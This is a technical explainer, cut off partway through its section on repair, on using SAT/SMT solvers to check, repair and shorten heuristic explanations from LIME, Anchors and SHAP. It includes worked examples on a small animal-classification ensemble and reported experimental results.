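# Checking, Repairing and Refining Heuristic Explanations of Machine Learning Models with Formal Methods

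## How heuristic explanations are made, and what would make one correct

Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) tries to make the predictions of machine learning models intelligible to people. Many common models, such as neural networks and large ensembles of decision trees, compute their outputs in too many arithmetic steps for a person to follow. An explanation usually concerns a single prediction. It might name the few facts about an applicant that led a model to refuse a loan, or the words that led it to class a review as favourable. The most popular tools produce explanations by running the model on a sample of altered inputs and summarising the results. They are quick and work on almost any model, but they offer no proof that the summary is true of the model. Explanations of this kind, which rely on sampling, approximation or gradients, are called *heuristic*.

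Engineers use formal methods to prove properties of hardware and software, and the same methods can check heuristic explanations. A researcher translates the model into logical and arithmetic constraints and gives these to a solver, a program that decides whether a set of constraints has a solution and returns one if it does. The solver can confirm a heuristic explanation or refute it with a concrete input, and further calls to it can repair a wrong explanation or shorten an unnecessarily long one. Checking an explanation requires a definition of a correct one, and the popular explanation tools were not designed around the definition that the solvers use.

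A *feature* is one of the pieces of information that a model receives about a case, such as a person's age, the presence of a word in a text, or whether an animal has fins. Each feature has a *domain*, the set of values it can take. If there are m features with domains D₁ to Dₘ, the *input space* is the product F = D₁ × … × Dₘ, which contains every combination of feature values, whether or not it occurs in reality. A *classifier* is a function κ that assigns a class to every point of F. The *instance* is the input v that somebody wants explained, together with its prediction κ(v).

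### LIME

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. "Model-agnostic" means that the method treats the classifier as a black box and needs only to submit inputs and read the outputs. LIME is based on the idea that a very crooked decision boundary may still look straight from close up, so a simple linear formula can approximate the model near one instance.

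LIME first represents the instance as a row of ones and zeros that stand for features a person can understand, such as whether a word is present or absent, or whether a patch of an image is visible or greyed out. For tabular data, according to the LIME package's documentation, a categorical feature becomes 1 if a sampled row has the same value as the instance and 0 otherwise. By default, the software divides numerical features into quartiles and then treats them the same way. The instance itself is therefore a row of ones.

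Next comes the perturbation. The program generates a few thousand altered inputs (5,000 by default for tables), for a text by keeping a random part of its words, for a table by drawing categorical values with the frequencies that they have in the training data. It asks the model for its output on each. Then it weights every altered input z by its closeness to the instance x,

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²),

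where D is a distance and σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. The last step fits a linear formula g(z′) = w · z′, in which z′ is the row of ones and zeros that belongs to z. The weights w should minimise

Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²,

where f(z) is the model's probability for the class in question, and at most K of them may differ from zero. Solving this exactly is intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues first pick K features with Lasso, a regression technique that pushes the weights of less useful features to zero, and then compute the weights of the chosen ones by least squares. What the user sees is a list of K features, each with a number for or against the prediction. On a laptop in 2016 this took under three seconds for a random forest of 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for a large image network.

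How local the result is depends on σ, which the package sets by default to 0.75 times the square root of the number of columns. With that value in the formula above and Euclidean distance between rows of ones and zeros, a row that shares no value with the instance still has a weight of exp(−1/0.5625), or about 0.17, compared with 1 for the instance itself. Even the most distant inputs therefore have some influence on a fit that is meant to be local.

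Ribeiro and colleagues claim that the explanation has local fidelity, meaning that the linear formula should match the classifier's behaviour near the instance. They do not claim that the listed features guarantee the prediction. They also concede that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is highly non-linear even in that neighbourhood. The package returns an R² score, which measures how well the formula fits the sampled outputs. A low score is a warning, but a high score is weaker evidence that the formula is faithful, because it comes from the same sample used to fit the formula. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) drew attention to sources of uncertainty in the fitting itself.

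Even so, LIME can help find faults in a classifier. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish newsgroup posts about atheism from posts about Christianity, and it reached 94% accuracy on held-out data. LIME's explanation for one post gave weight to the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A rough explanation is enough to find a fault like that, but not when somebody takes the listed features as the reason for the decision.

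### Anchors

The same three researchers soon recognised that a reader cannot tell which other inputs a linear explanation applies to. For example, a sentiment classifier may treat "not" as positive in a review that contains "not bad", and the LIME explanation of that prediction will give "not" a positive weight. A reader who applies this weight to a review containing "not good" will predict the wrong output. *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed explaining predictions with if-then rules instead, because a rule's conditions specify which inputs it covers. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) developed this proposal into the method that later work tests.

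An anchor is a rule A, a list of conditions that the instance x meets, such that other inputs which meet them nearly always get the same prediction. "Nearly always" has an exact meaning. Let D(z | A) be a distribution over altered inputs that satisfy A. The *precision* of the rule is the share of those inputs on which the model agrees with its prediction for x,

prec(A) = P(f(z) = f(x)), with z drawn from D(z | A),

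and A counts as an anchor if prec(A) ≥ τ. Ribeiro and colleagues set τ to 0.95. Nobody can compute the precision exactly for an arbitrary model and distribution, so they settle for a rule that passes the threshold with high probability, P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ, with δ = 0.05 in their experiments. Among the rules that pass, they prefer the one with the greatest *coverage*, the probability that the rule applies to a random draw from D.

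The search for such a rule starts with the empty rule, which applies to every input, and forms candidates by adding one condition at a time. To find the most precise candidates without running the model more often than necessary, the program uses an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must identify the best of several slot machines in few pulls. Each candidate rule is a machine, and each pull means drawing one altered input that satisfies the rule and running the model on it. The program keeps a confidence interval for the precision of every candidate. At each step it draws one more sample for the candidate with the highest estimated precision and one for the rival with the highest upper bound. It stops when that upper bound exceeds the leader's lower bound by no more than a tolerance of 0.1.

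In the full version, the program keeps the ten best candidates in each round and extends all of them, a technique called beam search. It discards any candidate with smaller coverage than the best anchor so far, since adding conditions can only shrink coverage. The search always ends, because the rule that lists every feature value of the instance is a valid anchor, though not a useful one.

For tabular data, the program makes each altered input by taking a whole row from a validation data set and overwriting the features that the rule mentions with the instance's values. The features outside the rule therefore keep the combinations they have in the data, and the estimate hardly covers combinations that no row contains.

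Anchors did well on precision, the measure they are designed to meet. Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users who applied explanations to unseen cases from three data sets, on income, recidivism and loans, with three types of model for each. The average precision was between 93.4% and 99.7% for anchors, and between 65.7% and 81.0% for LIME's linear formulas when users applied them to every case, however far it was from the one explained. In a study with 26 students, those who had seen one anchor for the income model were right in every prediction they made, but they made predictions for only 43.1% of cases. Those who had seen one LIME explanation made predictions for 89.2% of cases and were right 68.3% of the time. On the recidivism data, the students' predictions were about 98% correct with either method.

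An anchor therefore gives the user a probabilistic assurance. A rule at the threshold may fail for one matching input in twenty, and there is a further chance of up to 5% that the rule's true precision is below the threshold. Both figures hold only for the distribution from which the program drew its samples. Because the assurance is only probabilistic, two anchors with different predictions can apply to the same input. Ribeiro and colleagues call this unlikely and suggest alerting the user or raising the threshold. Rules also get longer near a decision boundary. When the income model gave one man a 0.57 probability of earning more than $50,000, the anchor listed nine of his twelve attributes.

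Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced the third popular method, SHAP, in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP gives each feature one number, derived from the Shapley value of game theory. These numbers and a base value (the model's average output) add up to the output for the instance. The exact numbers are hard to compute, so the software usually approximates them.

### An exact criterion

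*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) sorts explanations into two kinds. Feature selection explains why the model made a prediction by picking out a set of features and stating that if they have these values, the prediction follows. Anchors is a method of this kind. Feature attribution, which SHAP and LIME perform, gives each feature a degree of importance. The exact criterion applies to feature selection and requires an anchor's "if … then" rule to hold always rather than nearly always.

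A set X of features is a *sufficient set* for the instance v if

∀x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∈ X) → κ(x) = κ(v).

The formula means that the prediction stays the same whenever the features in X keep their values from the instance, whatever values the other features take. It includes no distribution or threshold. A single input that agrees with the instance on X but receives a different class shows that X is not sufficient. Two sufficient sets for different predictions can never apply to the same input, because the model would have to give that input two classes.

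Sufficiency alone is easy to achieve, because the set of all features is always sufficient (only the instance itself matches it), and adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. An explanation therefore also needs to be small. A *minimal sufficient set* is one from which no feature can be removed without losing the guarantee. A *smallest* sufficient set has the fewest features of any sufficient set. A minimal set is not always smallest. Suppose a bank's model grants a loan to anyone who has collateral, and also to anyone who has both a job and a clean credit record, and an applicant has all three. Collateral alone is a minimal sufficient set. The job and credit record together are another, since neither is enough by itself, but only the first set is smallest.

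The same applicant might ask a different question: what would have to be otherwise for the bank to say no? A set Y of features can change the prediction if

∃x ∈ F: (xᵢ = vᵢ for all i ∉ Y) and κ(x) ≠ κ(v),

which means that some new values for the features in Y, with everything else left alone, lead to another class. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of this kind. The applicant has two of them. Losing the collateral and the job would bring a refusal, and so would losing the collateral and the clean record.

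A feature is *relevant* to the prediction if it occurs in at least one minimal sufficient set. All three features in the example are relevant, though none is in every minimal sufficient set. If the bank also recorded the applicant's shoe size, that feature would be irrelevant.

According to *Trustable Explainable AI* (Marques-Silva, 2026), the minimal sufficient set was introduced twice, independently. It first appeared in mid-2018 as the "PI-explanation", named after the prime implicants of logic, in work on two-class classifiers. It appeared again in early 2019 as the "abductive explanation", in work that covered classifiers in general and relied on solvers. The two definitions are equivalent. A sufficient set that need not be minimal is called a "weak abductive explanation".

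Minimal sufficient sets and contrastive explanations determine each other through *hitting sets*. A hitting set of a collection of sets contains at least one element from each set, and it is minimal if removing any element would stop it from being a hitting set. The minimal sufficient sets of an instance are exactly the minimal hitting sets of its contrastive explanations, and vice versa.

A set of features is sufficient exactly when it hits every contrastive explanation, meaning that it shares at least one feature with each. Suppose that a set X shares no feature with some contrastive explanation Y. Then we can change the features in Y while holding X fixed, and since changing Y can alter the prediction, X is not sufficient. Now suppose that X is not sufficient. Then some input agrees with the instance on X but gets another class. The features on which the two differ all lie outside X and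 include a contrastive explanation, which X therefore does not hit. It follows that the minimal sufficient sets are the minimal hitting sets. The loan applicant has two contrastive explanations, collateral with job and collateral with record, so the minimal sufficient sets are collateral alone and job with record.

*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this relation for explanations of classifiers, using a known result about contradictory sets of constraints. That result links the minimal subsets that are already contradictory to the minimal subsets whose removal restores consistency. *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023) traces the idea back to earlier research on model-based diagnosis, the study of which components of a faulty device could account for its failure. A program that has found all the explanations of one kind can use the relation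 to compute all those of the other. Either kind also shows whether a feature is relevant, since a feature occurs in some minimal sufficient set if and only if it occurs in some contrastive explanation.

LIME and Anchors need only query access to a model, but an exact explanation requires a proof about every point of the input space, and that proof requires the model itself, written out as a formula. For a small enough model, a reader can do the solver's work by hand.

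### Seven trees and a pit viper

*On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2019) provides such a model, which sorts animals from a public data set into seven classes using 17 features per animal. It was trained with XGBoost, a widely used program for boosted trees, which are ensembles of decision trees whose scores add up to a total for each class. The model predicts the class with the highest total. Real ensembles have many trees per class, but this one has only one, and each tree tests a single feature. The data set records the number of legs, which Ignatiev and colleagues simplify to a yes-or-no feature for whether the animal has six.

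The instance is a pit viper. It has a tail, a backbone and venom, but no feathers, fins, milk or legs, so the answer to "six legs" is no. The last column of the table gives its scores.

| Class | Feature tested | Score if true | Score if false | Score of the pit viper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amphibian | tail | −0.0547 | 0.0079 | −0.0547 |
| Bird | feathers | 0.2853 | −0.0547 | −0.0547 |
| Bug | six legs | 0.1842 | −0.0552 | −0.0552 |
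| Fish | fins | 0.1946 | −0.0549 | −0.0549 |
| Invertebrate | backbone | −0.0550 | 0.1088 | −0.0550 |
| Mammal | milk | 0.3615 | −0.0537 | −0.0537 |
| Reptile | venomous | 0.0290 | −0.0445 | 0.0290 |

The reptile score is the only positive one, so the model predicts "reptile". Ignatiev and colleagues ran Anchors on this prediction, and it returned a rule with four conditions: an animal is a reptile if it has no hair, no milk, no fins, and the viper's value for "toothed". (Ignatiev and colleagues print the last condition once as "not toothed" and once as "toothed".) No tree tests hair or "toothed", so two of the rule's four features have no effect on the model's output for any animal. The inconsistency over "toothed" therefore makes no difference either.

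The reptile class can score at most 0.0290, and changing any one of five features of the viper, with nothing else altered, gives another class a higher score. Adding feathers raises the bird score to 0.2853, adding milk raises the mammal score to 0.3615, adding fins raises the fish score to 0.1946, giving it six legs raises the bug score to 0.1842, and removing the backbone raises the invertebrate score to 0.1088. Each of the five features is therefore a contrastive explanation on its own, and every sufficient set, and so every correct explanation of that kind, must contain all five.

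That leaves the features tail and venomous. With the other five fixed at the viper's values, the highest score among their classes is the mammal's −0.0537, and only four cases remain to compare.

| Tail | Venomous | Amphibian | Reptile | Best of the other five | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | −0.0547 | 0.0290 | −0.0537 | reptile |
| yes | no | −0.0547 | −0.0445 | −0.0537 | reptile |
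| no | yes | 0.0079 | 0.0290 | −0.0537 | reptile |
| no | no | 0.0079 | −0.0445 | −0.0537 | amphibian |

Taking away the tail does not change the prediction, and neither does taking away the venom. Taking away both does. The sixth and last contrastive explanation is therefore the pair of tail and venomous, and a sufficient set needs one of the two. The pit viper has exactly two minimal sufficient sets:

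- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, and tail;
- no feathers, no milk, backbone, no fins, not six legs, and venomous.

Both have six features, so both are also smallest. The hitting-set relation gives the same answer without the second table. Hitting the five single-member sets requires all five of their members, and hitting the pair requires only one of its two members, which can be either. In this model, seven features are relevant to the prediction, and the other ten, including hair and "toothed", are not.

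Ignatiev and colleagues computed the first of the two sets with their program. It leaves out venom, the only feature that the reptile tree tests, but the second row of the table shows why it is still correct. For an animal with a tail and the other five values, every rival class scores below −0.05, so a reptile score of −0.0445 is enough to win. The criterion concerns what the model does, so even a poor model can have correct explanations. Explanations within one model can also differ greatly in length. For a bear, which the model classes as a mammal, milk alone is sufficient, since 0.3615 is higher than any other score in the first table.

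The four cases also illustrate LIME's acknowledged limit. If 1 stands for "reptile" and 0 for anything else, the predictions in the second table are 1, 1, 1 and 0. No formula of the form a + b · tail + c · venomous fits all four, because the first three require b and c to be zero and a to be one, which makes the fourth 1 as well. A least-squares fit that weights the four cases equally gives 1.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. Its coefficients correctly show that tail and venom both count in favour of "reptile", but they cannot express that either one is enough.

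The Anchors rule rightly includes milk and fins, but it omits the backbone, the feathers, the six legs, and both tail and venom, so it misses four of the six contrastive explanations. It fixes two of the seven features that the model tests and leaves five free, so 32 combinations fit it, and the model classes three of them as reptiles. If all 32 were equally likely, the rule's precision would be 3/32, or about 9%. Anchors samples from rows of real data, where the precision can be quite different, and many of the 32 combinations describe animals that don't exist. But a common toad fits the rule, and the model classes it as an amphibian because it has neither tail nor venom.

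## Testing an explanation with a solver

The toad is a counterexample to the Anchors rule for the pit viper, and a reader can find it by hand in a model of seven one-question trees. Realistic ensembles have dozens of trees for each class, many testing the same features, so one change to the input can alter many scores at once. Once someone has written such a model as constraints, a solver can search it for counterexamples, including combinations of feature values that don't appear in the data.

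### From trees to constraints

Ignatiev and colleagues devised an encoding for boosted trees and built it into a program called XPlainer. The encoding reproduces how the model calculates scores but does not fix the input. A Boolean variable (true or false) represents the result of each feature test in the trees. A numerical variable r represents each tree's score, and a numerical variable v represents each class's total score.

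Every path from the root of a tree to a leaf becomes one implication. Its left side lists the answers along the path, and its right side gives the score at the leaf. The amphibian tree of the animal model asks only about the tail, so it has two paths:

tail → r₁ = −0.0547

¬tail → r₁ = 0.0079

*Beyond Explaining Predictions* (Chagas, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) encodes a tree that tests age and income as a set of implications, one of which is (age ≥ 30 ∧ income < 50k) → o₁ = 1, where o₁ is the tree's output. Every input follows exactly one path through a tree, so exactly one of the tree's implications applies and determines its score. Larger trees have implications with longer left sides. A tree of depth 3 has at most eight paths, so 50 such trees need at most 400 implications.

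One equation per class then adds up the scores of its trees. The animal model has one tree per class, so the equation for amphibians is simply v₁ = r₁. Finally, the prediction becomes a set of inequalities. Reptiles are class 7, and the model predicts "reptile" when

v₇ > v₁ ∧ v₇ > v₂ ∧ … ∧ v₇ > v₆.

For a model with two classes, Chagas and colleagues need only one sum over all trees, plus a constant learned in training. The sign of the total determines the class.

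A tree tests whether a numerical feature lies below a threshold. The encoding gives each test its own Boolean variable and links it to the feature's value with a constraint such as b ↔ (age < 30). Without these constraints, the solver could make "age < 20" true and "age < 30" false, and return an impossible person as a counterexample. A feature like age may have infinitely many values, but the model's thresholds divide them into a finite number of intervals, and the model treats all the values in one interval alike. A categorical feature gets one Boolean variable for each of its values, with a constraint that exactly one is true.

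XPlainer passes these constraints to Z3, a *satisfiability modulo theories* (SMT) solver, which can handle logical formulas that also contain arithmetic. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes two later encodings. One, from 2021, is for random forests, whose trees vote for a class, and it expresses the paths and the vote in logic without arithmetic. The other, from 2022, turns the comparison of class scores in boosted trees into an optimisation problem for a different kind of solver.

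### One call to the solver

Let M be the constraints that describe the model, E the explanation (the listed features, held at the instance's values), and π the inequalities for the prediction. The test asks the solver for a solution to

E ∧ M ∧ ¬π.

Any solution is an input that matches the explanation but gets a different prediction. If the solver finds one, it is a counterexample, and the tester can read off its feature values. If the solver proves that none exists, the explanation is a sufficient set. A single call determines which is the case, unless the solver runs out of time.

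For the pit viper, ¬π means that at least one of the other six classes scores at least as high as "reptile", so a tie counts against the explanation. Of the four features in the Anchors rule, only milk and fins occur in the constraints. The solver can choose the answers for tail, feathers, six legs, backbone and venom. One solution is an animal with a backbone and none of the other four. Its amphibian score is 0.0079 and its reptile score is −0.0445, so the model predicts "amphibian".

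This solution doesn't specify whether the animal lays eggs or lives in water, because no tree tests those features. Any animal that fits the rule and has these five feature values is a counterexample, and the toad is one. The toad is in the data set, so it is a possible animal, and a search through the data would also have found it. The solver is needed to find counterexamples that are not in the data and to prove that an explanation has none.

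The pit viper's minimal sufficient set that includes the tail is an example of the second case. It leaves only the answer for venom open, and the model predicts "reptile" either way, so the constraints have no solution.

A person can check those two cases. In a large ensemble, the solver must rule out whole groups of inputs at once, and in the worst case its running time still grows exponentially with the size of the model. Ignatiev (2020), in *Towards Trustable Explainable AI*, adds that when such solvers find no solution, they can write out a proof that a separate program can check.

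### Listing the counterexamples

A solver returns one solution at a time. To get another, the tester adds a constraint that forbids the last one and runs the solver again, until no solution is left or the list is long enough. It makes sense to forbid every input that matches the last one on all the conditions the model checks, rather than only that exact input. Otherwise the second counterexample could be a toad that differs from the first only in being domestic.

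Of the 32 patterns that fit the rule for the pit viper, 29 are counterexamples. In 16 of them, the animal has feathers and the model predicts a bird. In another eight, it has six legs but no feathers, and the model predicts a bug. In four more, it has no feathers, no backbone and some other number of legs, and the model predicts an invertebrate. The last is the toad's pattern. A single counterexample shows only that the rule is wrong, but the full list also shows which features the rule is missing. Ignatiev and colleagues propose using such lists to see when and why an explanation fails.

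### The experiment of 2019

With the encoding and the test in place, Ignatiev and colleagues measured how often the explanations of LIME and Anchors were sufficient. They used five public data sets with two classes each. Three came from the original evaluation of Anchors, and Ignatiev and colleagues prepared them in the same way:

- *adult*: whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000 a year;
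- *lending*: whether a loan on the Lending Club website turns out badly;
- *recidivism*: whether people released from North Carolina prisons in 1978 and 1980 reoffended.

The other two datasets came from research on fairness. *Compas* concerns the risk that criminal defendants will reoffend, and *german* labels credit applicants as good or bad risks.

For each data set, they trained an XGBoost model on a random 80% of the rows, with 50 trees per class and a depth of 3. More or deeper trees did not make the models much more accurate. They then ran both explainers on every distinct instance, 15,467 in all, and passed each explanation to XPlainer. If the solver found a counterexample, the explanation was *optimistic*. If there was none, XPlainer tried to remove features. If it succeeded, the explanation was *pessimistic*, meaning sufficient but longer than necessary. Explanations that passed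 both checks were correct and minimal.

LIME requires the user to set the number of features it lists. For each instance, Ignatiev and colleagues set this number to the size of a minimal sufficient set that XPlainer had already found, so a correct answer of that size always existed.

| Data set | Instances | Anchors: optimistic | Anchors: pessimistic | Anchors: correct and minimal | LIME: optimistic | LIME: pessimistic | LIME: correct and minimal |
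|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 5,579 | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 61.3% | 7.9% | 30.8% |
| lending | 4,414 | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 24.0% | 0.4% | 75.6% |
| recidivism | 3,696 | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 94.1% | 4.6% | 1.3% |
| compas | 778 | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 71.9% | 20.6% | 7.5% |
| german | 1,000 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 85.3% | 14.6% | 0.1% |

Across all instances, about 64% of the Anchors rules and 61% of the LIME sets had a counterexample. The check took between 0.05 and 0.17 seconds on average for four of the data sets and 1.33 seconds for *german*, while Anchors took between 0.10 and 0.39 seconds to produce an explanation.

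Anchors did worse than LIME on four of the five data sets, although it was designed to be more precise. The set-up may partly explain this. Anchors chose the length of its own rules, and on those four data sets they were shorter on average than the feature sets LIME had to produce. LIME had an advantage because fixing more features leaves fewer possible counterexamples.

If LIME's set of k features is pessimistic, some of those features are unnecessary, so the instance has a sufficient set with fewer than k features. XPlainer's set, which also has k features, is then not a smallest sufficient set, even though it is minimal. This was true of at least 14.6% of the instances in *german*.

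The *lending* data stand out, with 97% of the Anchors rules correct and minimal. Ignatiev and colleagues call this surprising and do not explain it, but a likely reason is that the minimal sufficient sets they found for *lending* were short, averaging 1.4 features, compared with averages between 4.2 and 9.0 on the other four datasets. If one or two features settle a prediction, changing the others never alters the output, and even a modest sample will show that. On *recidivism*, no prediction has a sufficient set with fewer than four features, but the Anchors rules contained 3.3 on average, so many of them were too short to be sufficient whichever features they listed. The good result on *lending* is therefore weak evidence that Anchors would do well on a model with long sufficient sets.

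### What the verdict means for LIME and Anchors

LIME returns a linear formula, which the testers turned into a set by keeping the listed features and ignoring the sizes of their weights. Marques-Silva (2023) states explicitly in *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* that the results for LIME and SHAP come from interpreting them as methods of feature selection. For 94.1% of the *recidivism* instances, someone who took LIME's list as the complete reason for the prediction would be wrong about at least one input. This percentage does not measure how well the formula fits the model near the instance.

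The two are still connected. Suppose a model were linear over the whole input space, so that its score was a constant plus a weight for every feature that agrees with the instance. The safest k features to hold fixed would then be the ones with the largest positive weights, because losing them would lower the score the most. If any set of k features was sufficient, that one would be. LIME was given a k for which a sufficient set existed, and it still failed to find one for most instances in four data sets. Either its weights were wrong or, more probably, these models are far from linear once all the remaining features can change. Ribeiro and colleagues claimed only that LIME is faithful near the instance, which is compatible with the second possibility.

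A fairer test of that claim is to compare LIME with the best linear formula available. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (2026) does this on seven classification data sets, using an exact optimiser that may use no more features than LIME. LIME's average error was 0.144 against the optimiser's 0.152 on the adult data, and 0.094 against 0.104 on the COMPAS data. LIME could have a lower error because the optimiser's formula had to match the model exactly at the instance, and LIME's did not. By this standard LIME is a competent method. The test with a solver, however, shows that its lists make poor sufficient sets. A user who reads a list as "the prediction follows from these facts" is mistaken, and the numbers beside the features do not prevent that misreading.

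The case against Anchors is more direct, because an anchor is already a rule. Marques-Silva cites Ribeiro and colleagues' description of an anchor, which says that changes to the other feature values "do not matter". Taken literally, this defines a sufficient set, and a solver can check whether an anchor is one. But their formal definition requires only high precision, so a rule can meet it and still have counterexamples.

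Later measurements suggest that this is common. In *Generating Global and Local Explanations for Tree-Ensemble Learning Methods* (2024), Anchors rules for random forests had an average precision between 0.98 and 1.00 on six data sets, including adult and compas. The 2019 results were for boosted trees, a different kind of model, so the two sets of figures do not contradict each other. Both are consistent with rules that hold for nearly all inputs that resemble the data and fail somewhere else in the input space. Marques-Silva grants that one can criticise the 2019 results for treating every combination of values as possible.

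### SHAP, and the tests since

In 2020 Ignatiev published the same table with a third explainer, SHAP. Like LIME, SHAP gives each feature a number, so the testers again had to turn the numbers into a set of features.

| Data set | SHAP: optimistic | SHAP: pessimistic | SHAP: correct and minimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| adult | 70.7% | 10.2% | 19.1% |
| lending | 17.0% | 2.5% | 80.5% |
| recidivism | 85.9% | 7.9% | 6.2% |
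| compas | 60.4% | 27.8% | 11.8% |
| german | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.0% |

About 58% of SHAP's sets had a counterexample, slightly fewer than with the other two methods. On *german*, more than a third of the sets were sufficient but too long, and none of the thousand was both correct and minimal. SHAP did best on *lending*, as the other two explainers had. Since the three work in different ways, this supports the view that the lending model, rather than a quirk of Anchors, explains the exception.

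Ignatiev conjectures that errors of this kind are intrinsic to heuristic methods that treat the model as a black box. A simple argument supports part of the conjecture. Suppose an explainer has queried some inputs and returned a set of features. Unless it has queried every input that matches the set, another model could give the same outputs for all the queried inputs but assign a different class to a matching input that was not queried. The explainer would have returned the same set for that model, and the set would be wrong. These methods therefore cannot guarantee sufficiency. The argument does not establish how often the sets will be wrong in practice, and *lending* illustrates that the rate depends on the model.

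These percentages are dated, since they describe five small models and the explanation software of 2019 and 2020. Later papers have often repeated them. Marques-Silva reprinted the figures for Anchors in 2023, and Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues cited Ignatiev's table in *PyXAI* (2024) as a reason to build a library of exact methods for tree-based models. Newer experiments study other models and other questions. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) found that, on neural networks, at most 25% of the explanations from Anchors and from another sampling method, SIS, were sufficient.

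In *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025) detect wrong anchors without encoding the model. They look for conflicts, which are pairs of anchors that apply to the same input but have different predictions. At least one anchor in each pair has a counterexample. The solver needs only the two anchors' conditions and constraints that keep each feature consistent, for example that a length of 17 is not also greater than 30. The method therefore works for any type of classifier.

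Ribeiro and colleagues had left open how to find such conflicts. Siala and colleagues repeated the original Anchors experiments on three data sets with four types of model, collected the anchors for all the validation data, and checked every pair of anchors with different predictions. The table gives the share of those pairs that conflict.

| Data set | Boosted trees | Random forest | Logistic regression | Neural network |
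|---|---|---|---|---|
| recidivism | 0.31% | 0.25% | 7.81% | 0.52% |
| lending | 2.47% | 1.18% | 9.38% | 1.07% |
| adult | 4.03% | 3.27% | 7.86% | 3.61% |

Conflicts occurred in all twelve cases. The percentages are shares of anchor pairs, so even a small percentage can mean many conflicts. For the boosted trees on *adult*, 565 anchors produced 3,195 conflicting pairs. Siala and colleagues observe that more accurate models tend to have fewer conflicts and suggest that the quality of anchors depends on the quality of the model. On *lending*, however, the neural network had both the lowest test accuracy (82.54%) and the smallest share of conflicts.

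Many anchors can be wrong even when only a small share of them conflict. In 2019 nearly every anchor for the boosted trees on *recidivism* had a counterexample, yet *recidivism* has the fewest conflicts for boosted trees in the new table. The trained models are different, but there is also a general reason for the gap. The search for conflicts detects a wrong anchor only if it overlaps with another anchor that has a different prediction, and some rules on this data set have as many as 17 conditions, which makes overlap unlikely. The search takes little computation and can prove that some anchors are wrong, but showing that an anchor is correct requires a test against the model.

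Chagas and colleagues pointed out in 2026 that an explanation that passes the check, and so is a sufficient set, guarantees the class but not the model's confidence in it. In their example, two small trees distinguish the iris species *setosa* from other irises. For one flower, a petal width of 1.9 is sufficient on its own for "setosa". Depending on petal length, a flower with that width has a total score of −5 or −3, which corresponds to a probability of about 99.3% or 95.3% for *setosa*. With hundreds of trees the range can be much wider, and a proved explanation may cover inputs that the model classifies with a probability close to 50%.

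To find the weakest case, Chagas and colleagues keep the constraints for the model and the explanation, but have the solver search for the matching input whose score is closest to the decision boundary. The ordinary test only checks whether that score is still on the right side of the boundary. In the small pit viper example, the margin also varies between matching inputs. With the six-feature set that includes the tail, the model classifies an animal as a reptile by a margin of 0.0827 over the next class if it is venomous, and by 0.0092 if it is not.

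## Repairing a wrong explanation and shortening a correct one

A counterexample proves that an explanation is wrong but doesn't provide a correct one. Ignatiev and colleagues therefore gave XPlainer two further procedures. *Repair* replaces an optimistic explanation with a minimal sufficient set, and *refinement* removes the unnecessary features from a pessimistic one. Both are versions of the same deletion algorithm, which runs the solver test once per feature and can also work without a heuristic explanation.

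### Dropping features one at a time

Deletion starts from a set of features that is certain to be sufficient, usually all of them. The program goes through the features in some order. For each one, it uses the solver to check whether the current set would still guarantee the prediction without that feature. The program permanently drops the feature if the solver proves that it would, and keeps the feature if the solver finds a counterexample. After one pass, the program returns the remaining features.

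Ignatiev and colleagues illustrate this with the bear, which their animal model classifies as a mammal. The program first drops the ten features that no tree tests. It then lets feathers vary. The bird score can now rise to 0.2853, but milk gives the mammal class 0.3615, so the program drops feathers. Next it lets milk vary as well. The solver finds an animal with feathers and no milk, which the model classifies as a bird, so the program keeps milk. With milk fixed, no other class can reach 0.3615, so the program drops the remaining five features, leaving milk as the whole explanation.

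The method predates its use in XAI. *FAME* (2026), a paper on formal explanations for neural networks, traces it to work from 1991, and Chagas and colleagues still use it in the same form.

The program tests each feature only once, which is enough to make the result minimal even though the set may keep shrinking after a test. Let X be the final set and f any feature in it. When the program tested f, the current set S contained all of X, and the solver found an input that agrees with the instance on every feature in S other than f but gets another class. Because X is part of S, this input also agrees with the instance on every feature in X other than f. So X without f is not sufficient, and f cannot be removed.

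Wu, Wu and Barrett (2022) point out in *VeriX* that the program produces a useful by-product. For every feature that stays in the explanation, it has already computed a counterexample showing how the prediction can change without that feature.

Marques-Silva warns that the rule fails once an explanation only has to be right with some probability. Suppose a bank refuses only applicants who have debts and no guarantor, all four combinations of debts and guarantor are equally likely, and an explanation must have a precision of at least 70%. The program has to explain why an applicant with debts and a guarantor gets a loan. It first tries to drop the guarantor, but only half of the applicants with debts get a loan, so the guarantor stays. It then drops the debts, because everyone with a guarantor gets a loan. The resulting set, "guarantor", is not minimal, because the empty set already has a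 precision of 75%.

### Repairing an optimistic explanation

To repair a wrong explanation, the program starts from the full instance and deletes unnecessary features one at a time. It tests the features outside the heuristic explanation first and the explanation's own features last. Features tested early are the most likely to be unnecessary, because nearly all the others are still fixed, so this order tends to preserve the heuristic's features.

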